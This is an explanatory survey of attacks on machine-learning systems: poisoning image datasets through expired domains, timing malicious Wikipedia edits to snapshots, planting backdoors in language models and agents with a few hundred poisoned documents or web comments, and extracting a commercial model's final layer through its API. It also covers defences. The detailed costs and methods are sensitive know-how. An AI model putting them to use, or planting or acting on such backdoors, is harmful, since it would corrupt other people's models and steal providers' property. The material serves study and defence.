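An attacker can also tamper with the data a model will learn from, which is called poisoning. For years, researchers assumed that the attacker could do this and studied how much damage would follow or how a defender might notice. The assumption looks doubtful for most companies, since only 6.6% of the participants in Grosse and colleagues' survey said that outsiders could reach their training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines a question the earlier papers had skipped, which is how an attacker could get poisoned examples into a dataset that other people collect. For some of the most popular image datasets, an attacker could do it by renting abandoned web domains for less than $60 a year.

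### Why a published dataset can still change

The largest image datasets are too big to distribute as files. The five billion images in LAION-5B, for example, would fill several hundred terabytes. Copyright and privacy rules also discourage publishers from sharing other people's pictures. Publishers therefore release a list of image web addresses with captions, which are usually taken automatically from the pages where the images appeared. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the list and then fetches the images from those addresses.

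The person who uses the list may therefore get different images from the ones its compilers saw. Carlini and his co-authors use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this difference. The easiest way to carry one out is to take over an expired domain name. Domain names are rented, and when the holder stops paying, anyone else can rent the name and put any picture they like at the old addresses. They can't change the captions, because those are in the published list.

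Criminals already buy expired domains to take over the email accounts attached to them, or to spread malware through websites that still load code from the old address. Poisoning a dataset this way takes the same skills.

### Ranking domains by images per dollar

In May and August 2022, the researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if at least one registrar (a company that sells domain names) then offered it for sale. They left out domains held by speculators, which are often expensive and slow to buy.

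An attacker on a small budget wants as many images per dollar as possible. Suppose three expired domains are for sale. One costs $10 a year and hosts 20,000 of the dataset's images, another costs $30 and hosts 45,000, and a third costs $5 and hosts 1,000. They offer 2,000, 1,500 and 200 images per dollar, so the cheapest domain is the worst value. An attacker with $40 gets the most images, 65,000, by buying the $10 and $30 domains.

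Carlini and colleagues ranked the real domains in this way, using Google Domains' prices from July 2023. They report that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. LAION-400M lists 408 million images, so 0.01% is about 40,800 images, at about $0.0015 each a year.

The paper's abstract makes the $60 claim only for LAION-400M and COYO-700M. This seems safer because, according to the paper's table, $1,000 would buy just "at least 0.01%" of the much larger LAION-2B-en. The table below covers six of the paper's datasets. The figures for buyable data and downloads are minimums, and the number of images for $1,000 is calculated from the other columns.

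| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 | Full downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
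| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | 15 |

More of the domains in older datasets have expired, so an attacker can buy control of a larger share of their images. With $1,000, an attacker can control six times as large a share of FaceScrub as of COYO-700M, but over 1,200 times as many images in COYO-700M, because it is a much larger dataset.

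The cost per image also rises with the budget, because an attacker would buy the cheapest images first. In LAION-400M, it is about $0.0015 on a budget of $60 and about $0.005 on a budget of $1,000.

Even a new dataset can contain dead links. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Some of the domains had expired during the nearly one year its publishers spent compiling the list.

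### Who still downloads the images

Buying a domain can affect only people who download the images afterwards. To find out how many people still download the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They logged every request for twelve months from August 2022. Their server answered each image request with an error message, so nobody received anything harmful.

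About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images hosted on their six domains, including at least one from each domain, and if at least half of its requests to all their domains were for that dataset. Over six months, more than 800 downloads met these conditions, and an attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned all of them. The true number is probably higher, because this method misses anyone who spread a download over several machines.

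At ten downloads a month, $60 would put poisoned images into about 120 copies of LAION-400M in a year, or one copy for every 50 cents. Nobody knows who made those copies. The total counts a student's experiment the same as a commercial product, and the attack can't affect a company that saved the images in 2021. On the other hand, many people train on smaller collections drawn from the big lists, such as LAION-Aesthetics, and the strict test excludes most of them.

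### Images with the right captions

To test whether so few images could change a model, the researchers replaced some of the images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of many kinds of object and picking the closest match.

The attacker wanted to make the model give one particular picture a wrong label, such as "apple". The researchers found 1,000 entries whose captions contained that label and whose domains were for sale, and put the picture at all 1,000 addresses. The model therefore trained on it repeatedly alongside captions about apples. The 1,000 changed images made up 0.00025% of the dataset. The researchers did this for ten labels, each with its own picture, and the attack worked for six.

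In another test, the researchers tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat a harmless picture as pornographic or otherwise unsafe. They used entries that the dataset marked as unsafe, again 1,000 for each of ten pictures, and succeeded about 90% of the time. Someone might use this attack to get a rival's advertisements blocked.

This attacker needs far fewer images than $60 would buy, but needs particular ones. The domains for all ten labels cost at most $1,000, or up to ten cents for each of 10,000 images. That is nearly 70 times the price of an arbitrary image in LAION-400M. Six of the ten attempts succeeded, so the domains cost up to about $167 per success. That is still very little money, but it is a better estimate than $60 of the cost of achieving a specific result.

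The success rates are rough estimates. Training a model of this kind is expensive, so the researchers trained only one, with all the attacks included at once. Ten attempts are also too few to tell a 60% success rate from, say, 40%.

### What the $60 leaves out

The $60 covers only a year's rent for the domains, which the attacker must first find. LAION-400M has 5.6 million domains, and checking each one once takes about three hours at the researchers' self-imposed limit of 500 lookups a second. The attacker must then compare prices, match domains with captions and set up a server. If this took two working days at the $400 a day assumed for the evasion contest, the total would rise from $60 to $860, and the domains would account for 7% of it.

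The attacker also has to wait for a victim, and the rent is due every year. Catching a company that downloads the dataset in three years' time means paying at least three times. After that, someone still has to train a model on the images and use it in a way that matters to the attacker.

The $60 estimate also omits the chance that the poison never reaches the model. In the test, 1,000 addresses delivered the same picture, and a developer who removes duplicate images before training would probably discard most of the copies. An attacker could try to get around this, but that takes more work and may weaken the attack.

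The risk of getting caught seems low but not zero. The date a domain last changed hands is often public, and anyone who kept the original images can see which ones have changed. Carlini and his co-authors used both signs to look for real attacks. In CC-3M, where they had the original images, they found one suspicious domain among those hosting more than ten images. Its owner was a speculator who had replaced every picture with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, the images at about 183 million addresses had changed by August 2022, so they checked only a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious.

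That is reasonable evidence that nobody had poisoned these two datasets on a large scale by 2022. It is much weaker evidence about small attacks, because the sample covered only a tiny part of LAION-400M's domains and an attacker needs just 1,000 images.

### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

An attacker can tamper with text datasets without spending any money. Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most language models train on it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment has little chance of ending up in a dataset. But Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and instead publishes full snapshots. In 2022, English Wikipedia did this on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a malicious edit is on a page when the page is copied, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site a minute later.

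Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. It depends on knowing when the program will reach a particular article. The snapshot took nearly a day, the program worked through the articles in a fixed order, and Wikipedia announced when each snapshot started. The speed also hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. The researchers could therefore predict

time of copying ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of copying last time − start of last snapshot)

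If the last snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 9:40, and the new one begins at 1:00, the program should reach the article at about 10:40. Wikipedia doesn't publish the time at which it copied each article, but it records the time of every edit. By checking which edits the last snapshot included, the researchers could narrow the time down to within about 27 minutes on average. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were within about 30 minutes of their best later estimate of the actual time.

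An attacker should therefore allow for an error of about an hour. The researchers examined 18 months of edits that volunteers later undid and found that about 32% lasted more than an hour. An edit can also come too late, after the program has already copied the page. Allowing for both problems, the researchers estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

The researchers chose cautious assumptions about timing, and an attacker could repeat an edit after a volunteer had removed it. But the estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast one person can edit and its bans on vandals, which would make thousands of edits in a day very difficult. The researchers thought it unethical to test the attack, so they made no edits.

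Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier targets. The estimated share of malicious edits that would get into a snapshot is higher than for English in 22 of the 35 other languages studied, and ranges from 0.95% to 25.3%. Snapshots of smaller editions take less time, so their timing is easier to predict. Non-English datasets also rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

Wikipedia accounts and edits are free, so this attack takes only time and attention. An attacker targeting a few obscure articles might spend an afternoon studying old snapshots and a few minutes editing on the right day. The researchers suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors. Volunteers had undone about half of the bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the number left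 in a snapshot by a factor of five. Staff at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

### Checking images against a fingerprint

The defence against expired domains is cryptographic hashing, which predates the attack. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different one. If the publishers store a hash of every image when they compile the list, anyone who downloads the images later can recompute the hashes and discard any image that doesn't match.

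After the researchers warned them, the publishers of CC-3M, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B released SHA-256 hashes for the images. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to check these hashes. With the option switched on, an attacker gains nothing by buying a domain, because replaced images fail the check.

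But a strict hash check also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. Website owners had resized, cropped or compressed the rest, so a strict check would discard about 60% of the available images along with any poisoned ones. LAION-400M's publishers made the check optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. A looser fingerprint that ignores small changes, like the one included with COYO-700M, would keep more images, but attackers can alter a picture so that its loose fingerprint still matches.

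The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked them. Their own table lists FaceScrub and PubFig as exceptions that come with hashes, but these datasets are small and hardly anyone checks the hashes. Only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. Three more datasets came out without hashes after the paper's first version was published.

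### 250 documents or 0.1%?

The table of image datasets showed that a large percentage can mean very few images. For language models, the poisoning rate misleads in the other direction, by making an attack look harder than it is. Earlier experiments often assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the training text. Under this assumption, an attacker has to write more text as models grow, because larger models train on more text.

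*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this assumption and found that about 250 documents can be enough. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published it in October 2025. They trained 72 models of four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per weight, with half or twice as much for some of the smaller models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began like a normal text, then contained a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. The goal was a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

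The researchers then gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is, and gibberish scores very high. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

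The next table compares the 250 documents with the old assumption. The last column shows how many poisoned documents, at their average length of 1,680 tokens, would make up 0.1% of the training text.

| Weights in the model | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
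| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

For the largest model, the old assumption overstates the work by a factor of about 600. It also gets the trend wrong, because if 250 documents are enough at any size, a bigger training set gives the attacker more places to plant them without raising the number needed. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text.

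The same thing happened when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for it to do so more than 80% of the time, whether the set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all.

A percentage still makes sense for an attacker who just wants to make the model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of random corruption and compared them with clean models of the same size. The relative loss of quality on clean text, Δ, roughly followed

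Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. Suppose a were 0.5. Diluting the same poison with 100 times as much clean text would then make the damage ten times smaller. A saboteur therefore has to keep up with the size of the dataset, while someone planting a backdoor apparently doesn't. Halder and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and they used higher poisoning rates than studies of backdoors do.

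### Does the number hold for worse behaviour?

Most attackers would want something more useful than gibberish. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, and that earlier work had found backdoors for such behaviour harder to plant.

Developers also train a model further before releasing it, which may remove the backdoor. The 2025 researchers tested this on a model with 6.9 billion weights, in which they had also planted the German backdoor. After they trained it on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, it almost never switched language. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. But these examples taught the model the opposite of what the attacker wanted, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train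 against.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poison was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing whenever it came across a trigger. The backdoor often survived the developers' later training stages, which were all clean. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger and 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent ran the command in response to 92.7% of test prompts, the 1.7-billion-weight agent in response to 51.9% and the smallest in response to 13.1%.

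These rates are generous to the attacker, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as a success if it misbehaved even once. The attack worked far less well at lower poisoning rates. With the weaker trigger, its success rate on the largest model fell from 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The last two results are within the noise of single training runs. The 0.0005% rate was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as had been enough to cause gibberish.

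So 250 documents are not always enough, and harder behaviour seems to take many more. The experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data matters for such behaviour, because all of the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. It suggests that larger models are easier to poison. Agents in commercial use are much larger than 4 billion weights, so the low success rates with few poisoned documents may understate the danger to them.

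Writing the documents would be cheap. A rate of 0.1% came to about 500,000 short documents, or 100 million tokens. A language model could write them for about $1,000, assuming a price of $10 per million tokens.

### The price of medical misinformation

According to the New York hospital system NYU Langone, its neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team published a study of medical misinformation in training data in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that they made 0.001% of a language model's training data medical misinformation, then gave the model prompts designed to draw out bad advice. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language tests stayed the same, so a hospital choosing a model by those scores would not have detected the problem.

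The review calls the process low-cost and technically simple. A rough calculation supports the claim about cost. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, which would cost about $10 at the price assumed above. For a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the cost would rise to $1,000 if the attacker has to reach the same percentage, but stay at $10 if the attacker only needs a fixed number of documents, as was the case for gibberish.

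Both amounts cover only writing the text. Oermann's team added it to the training data themselves, the step that Carlini and his co-authors say earlier researchers took for granted. The effect looks modest compared with a backdoor that works nearly every time, but even a small increase in bad advice could matter in a system that answers millions of patients.

The team also built a defence that checks the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This kind of check works whatever the source of the error, so a hospital could use it without knowing whether anyone had poisoned the model.

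### Getting the documents in

Anthropic argued that its result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main problem was already getting any particular text into the training data, rather than the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

The expired domains don't solve this problem for most text. Wikipedia might, but at a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits to get 250 of them into one snapshot. At two minutes each, that is 128 hours of work, which would have to be done in less than a day. The attacker can't accumulate edits across snapshots either, because each snapshot is a fresh copy of the encyclopedia.

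Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered the comment sections of ordinary websites instead. They estimated the chance that a planted comment would reach a training set by multiplying the chances of getting through three stages:

1. **The page accepts comments.** Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for language models, 3.4% had a comment section.
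2. **The comment survives the conversion to plain text.** Programs strip out menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the comments got through.
3. **The page passes the filters.** Developers discard pages that are too short, in the wrong language or badly written, which left 5.5%.

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. But 96.6% of those pages have no comment section and a program can skip them, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. At a minute each, that is 105 hours of typing, or about $5,300 at $400 a day. A program that posted the comments automatically would reduce the labour to a few days of setup.

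The estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues pasted their comments into stored copies of pages to avoid harming real websites, so no spam filter or moderator had a chance to remove them. Their comments were also only about 37 words long, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. There is no reason to think that 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the researchers' tests, this removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims about products.

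The text of an advertisement never reaches the training data, because Common Crawl stores pages before the advertisements load. Otherwise, the attack would have had a market price, since anyone can buy advertising space on thousands of websites.

For the more harmful backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, placing the documents would be far harder than writing them. Getting 500,000 documents through the same filters would take about 12.6 million comments. At a minute each, one person would need more than 100 years of full-time work to post them. Even if the posting were automated, somebody would probably notice that many comments.

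Graf and colleagues also tested whether short comments change what a model prefers. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that included comments praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model favoured the praised company in 52.5% of comparisons when trained on clean text and in 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned. Ordinary training to follow instructions shrank this gap from 11 percentage points to about 2, which may be little more than chance. The effect generally faded more in larger models.

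Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. The likely reason is that instruction training is full of everyday questions, including ones that ask for opinions and comparisons, which overwrite a bias about aircraft makers but don't affect a rule about a trigger that never appears in them. An attacker promoting a product would then get much less for the money than one planting a hidden command. For the largest model, 0.001% of the text was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. The attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the training data, for a shift of about two points.

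## Extracting one layer of a commercial language model for under $20

Anyone who wants to steal a commercial language model can start by buying access to it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent a total of $16 on ordinary queries to two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and worked out all the weights in the last layer of each, up to one unavoidable ambiguity.

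The new attack starts from a model's output, whereas earlier methods for recovering a model's exact weights began at the input and worked towards the output. Those methods succeeded only on small, simple networks, partly because they needed to make tiny changes to the input, and a language model accepts only whole tokens.

### From hidden vector to next token

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, whose length, h, is the hidden size. The last layer is a table of weights called the projection matrix, W, with one row of h weights for every token in the vocabulary. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, the same way the toy spam filter scored a message, with the hidden vector as the inputs and that token's row as the weights. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

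The attack depends on the model's vocabulary being much bigger than its hidden size. LLaMA 7B, for example, a model with public weights, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096.

The table shows the projection matrix of an example model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of 2, and the model's logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (2, −1) |
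|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | −1, 3 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

An outsider sees only the logits in the last three columns. The third of these is the second minus the first, for every token. This is no accident. Each column is a mixture of the two columns of W, so once the outsider has two different answers, every later answer is a mixture of those two. In the language of matrices, if Q holds the logits for many prompts and H holds the hidden vectors, then

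Q = W × H

and the rank of Q, the number of columns that are not mixtures of the others, can't exceed h. With enough varied prompts it normally equals h. An outsider can therefore find the hidden size by collecting answers until new ones stop adding anything.

Real answers contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that breaks a table of numbers into independent patterns and gives the strength of each, called its singular value. The singular values for the three columns above are about 9.4, 7.6 and 0. With rounding errors, the last would be tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the values.

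Carlini and colleagues first tried this on models whose weights are public. One had a hidden size of 2,048. With 1,536 answers there was no drop, but with more than 2,048 the drop appeared almost exactly where it should. The estimate was within one of the true hidden size for five of the six models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose hidden size of 768 was estimated as 757 because eleven of its dimensions were too weak to show up at the model's normal numerical precision.

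### Recovering the weights, almost

The same calculation also yields W, with one ambiguity. In the toy model, the outsider could simply use the first two columns of logits as a projection matrix. The hidden vectors for the three prompts would then have to be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). These differ from the true ones, but they give exactly the same logits. What the outsider has is W × G, where G is an unknown 2 × 2 table that mixes the columns. (The real attack takes its version of W from the singular value decomposition, which is more precise.)

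No one can fully resolve the ambiguity from the outputs alone, because models with different matrices can give identical answers to every prompt. The ambiguity is small, though. Babbage-002, a later OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 101,281 tokens and a hidden size of 1,536, so W contains about 156 million weights and G only 2.4 million numbers.

### How queries become dollars

The researchers knew of no company that showed its customers the logits. At the time, OpenAI's API showed only the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to discourage a chatbot from using a particular word. Combining the two features revealed far more than either alone, because the researchers could push four tokens at a time into the top five and compare them with the model's usual first choice,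 which stayed there too.

Each query therefore revealed four logits. For a model with a hidden size h of 2,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, an attacker who could see every logit would need a little over 2,000 queries. Reading the same 200 million logits four at a time takes 50 million queries. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens per prompt.

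OpenAI charged by the token, and the shortest possible query used one token for the prompt and one for the answer, or half a token per logit. The researchers lowered this by having the model write a longer answer and reading four logits at every step. If the answer has m tokens, the cost is

tokens per logit = (1 + m) ÷ 4m

which is 0.5 for one token and 0.275 for ten. Chat models pushed it up again, because OpenAI added about seven tokens to every message. A query with a one-token answer then cost nine tokens instead of two.

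The next table gives the researchers' prices. OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
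| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

According to the paper's abstract, recovering the whole matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. In the table, this holds only for the "instruct" version. The chat version would cost four times as much, probably in large part because of the extra tokens. To protect OpenAI's weights, the researchers didn't extract these matrices.

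For ada and babbage, the recovered weights closely matched the real ones. After correcting for the unknown matrix G, the typical error in a weight was 0.0005 to 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly filled matrix.

The attack looks much harder measured in queries than in dollars. The attack on Ada took up to 20 million queries, far more than most participants in Grosse and colleagues' survey said their systems allowed outsiders to make. At the $1 per 1,000 queries that commercial image classifiers charged, 20 million would cost $20,000. OpenAI charged about 20 cents per million very short queries, so the attack cost $4.

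### What the $16 leaves out

Like the $60 for expired domains, the $16 covers only fees. A 2024 blog post by the same team, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, gives some idea of the time and effort involved. The team found the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of the day. They built a working version in November. The paper has thirteen authors. An attacker who read it afterwards could have skipped most of that work, but the first attacker would have had to do it.

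Elapsed time is also missing. At an assumed limit of 1,000 queries a minute, 20 million queries take two weeks with one account. The attack on gpt-3.5-turbo would need an estimated 400 million queries at most, which would take about nine months unless the attacker pays for more accounts.

The researchers had no need to hide, because OpenAI had approved the extraction in advance. They deleted the data afterwards. A real attacker might have had accounts closed, since millions of one-token queries with unusual logit biases don't look like normal use. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for such patterns, but note that attackers have often got around similar defences.

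### A second team, and a different price

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. Between 1 and 19 February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 answers from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the hidden size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two or sums of them, and about 500 faulty answers would have been enough to inflate the measurement. From that size, they guessed that the model had about 7 billion weights, but noted that some designs have many more weights at the same hidden size. The confirmed number is secret, so outsiders cannot check either guess.

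They say that this kind of information cost under $1,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Their own calculations give a wider range. For a model like it, collecting enough complete answers to describe every possible output would cost:

| What the API does | Queries per complete answer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the top five log probabilities | 20,000 | $410 |
| The same, with a method that resists rounding errors | 25,000 | $512 |
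| Gives varying answers to the same query | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Returns only the chosen token | 800,000 | $16,384 |

All the prices are based on the same charge, about $5 per million queries, and the same result. Only the interface and the method differ, and the most expensive attack costs 40 times as much as the cheapest. OpenAI's API gave Finlayson and colleagues varying answers, so they had to use the method in the third row. Carlini's team apparently had no such trouble, perhaps because they had access to a more stable version. The two teams may therefore have paid for slightly different services, although they worked at about the same time on models with nearly the same name.

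### What a single layer is worth

An attacker can't run a model with only its last layer. That layer, the projection matrix, turns hidden vectors into logits, but the layers that produce the hidden vectors stay secret and hold nearly all of the weights. In LLaMA 7B, the projection matrix has about 131 million weights, just under 2% of the total.

The attack also can't extract deeper layers. It works because the last step is plain multiplication and addition, and the blog post explains that a single non-linear step is enough to break it. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, suggests that spending more money wouldn't help. In a toy network with one more layer, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one of the deeper matrices could change without affecting any output. Those weights mattered only for hidden values that never occurred, so no number of queries could reveal them.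 A toy network proves little about a commercial model, but *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), which shows how to recover weights from deeper parts of a model under simplified conditions, also expects no immediate practical consequences.

Carlini and colleagues say that knowing the layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences. The attack may not be worth even $16 to a thief who can't sell the result. Finlayson's team agrees that a competitor would gain little from knowing the hidden size, since the training data and the engineering would still be secret.

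The layer still reveals the hidden size, which gives a rough idea of how big a model is, something companies such as OpenAI treat as a trade secret. It also lets an attacker get later complete outputs with fewer queries. In the toy example, the logits of tokens A and B for prompt 3 (2 and −1) are enough to work out that the third column is the second minus the first, and so to predict C, D and E without querying them. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the same shortcut would cut the number of queries for each further complete output by a factor of about 25. Finlayson and colleagues consider this the most dangerous consequence because it helps anyone who wants complete outputs in order to copy the model's behaviour.

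Customers can also use the measurement to check whether a company has secretly replaced a model with a cheaper one, since the swap may change the hidden size. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which studies how to verify which model an API serves, considers this test. A complete set of logits can identify the exact version of a model, since two versions almost never share the same set of possible outputs. Finlayson and colleagues therefore argue that the leak may be more of a feature than a bug.

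### What the providers changed

The researchers told the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. A customer complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, that code from a month earlier had stopped working. Adding a bias still affected which token the model chose, but it no longer changed the log probabilities the API returned. The attack could therefore no longer bring other tokens into the top five to read their log probabilities.

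That change blocked the earlier attack but not a slower one. An attacker can still adjust a token's bias until the model just starts to choose that token. The bias at that point equals the gap between the token's logit and that of the model's first choice. Each query reveals only whether the model chose the token, so a simple search took about ten queries per logit in the researchers' tests. Their best version adjusted many tokens at once and took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query before the change. That is within about a factor of two of the minimum they calculated for any such method.

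Carlini and colleagues estimate that the price rises about tenfold overall, and the most expensive row in the table above costs 40 times as much as the cheapest. The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would therefore rise from $2,000 to between $20,000 and $80,000, which a rival company could easily pay. Time might be a bigger obstacle, because extracting the whole matrix at 3.7 queries per logit takes up to 6 billion queries. At 1,000 queries a minute, that would take 11 years with one account, or six weeks with 100.

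Companies such as Anthropic that had never offered the bias setting were not exposed. Removing the setting would be the safest response, but customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as forcing answers into a fixed format. Carlini's team suggested letting customers ban tokens instead of adjusting them. They also suggested adding random extra dimensions to the hidden vector as a decoy. These would be too weak to affect the text but strong enough that an attacker would count them. In a test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024.

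### Does noise help?

Another defence is to add noise to the logits, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of doing it. Fresh random noise on every answer is a weak defence because the attacker can repeat each prompt and average the results. About 40 repetitions were enough in the tests, so the noise only multiplies the attacker's bill. Adding the same noise to every prompt does not help, since it leaves the rank practically unchanged.

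They also tried sorting the noise into the same order as the logits, so that the model's ranking of tokens stayed the same. This unexpectedly failed because the order carried the information, so the sorted noise alone was enough to reveal the hidden size.

The version they recommend uses a secret key to compute noise from the hidden vector. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't average it out by repeating the prompt, and different prompts get unrelated noise. A preliminary adjustment to the logits mostly preserves the order of the model's most likely tokens. This defence stopped every attack they tried and kept text quality high. However, they designed the attacks themselves, and the results of Nasr and colleagues on broken defences are a good reason to wait until someone else has tried to break this one.

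Khilar's toy model suggests that a company that adds a little noise to its model's outputs may protect the weights but still reveal the hidden size. The drop in the singular values that reveals the size remained visible at every noise level tested, while the error in the recovered weight matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

### Repricing the attack in 2025 and 2026

Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. The hidden vectors then all lie on a sphere, and multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid in h dimensions. An attacker who finds the exact shape can narrow the unknown mixing G down to a rotation, which removes about half of the missing numbers.

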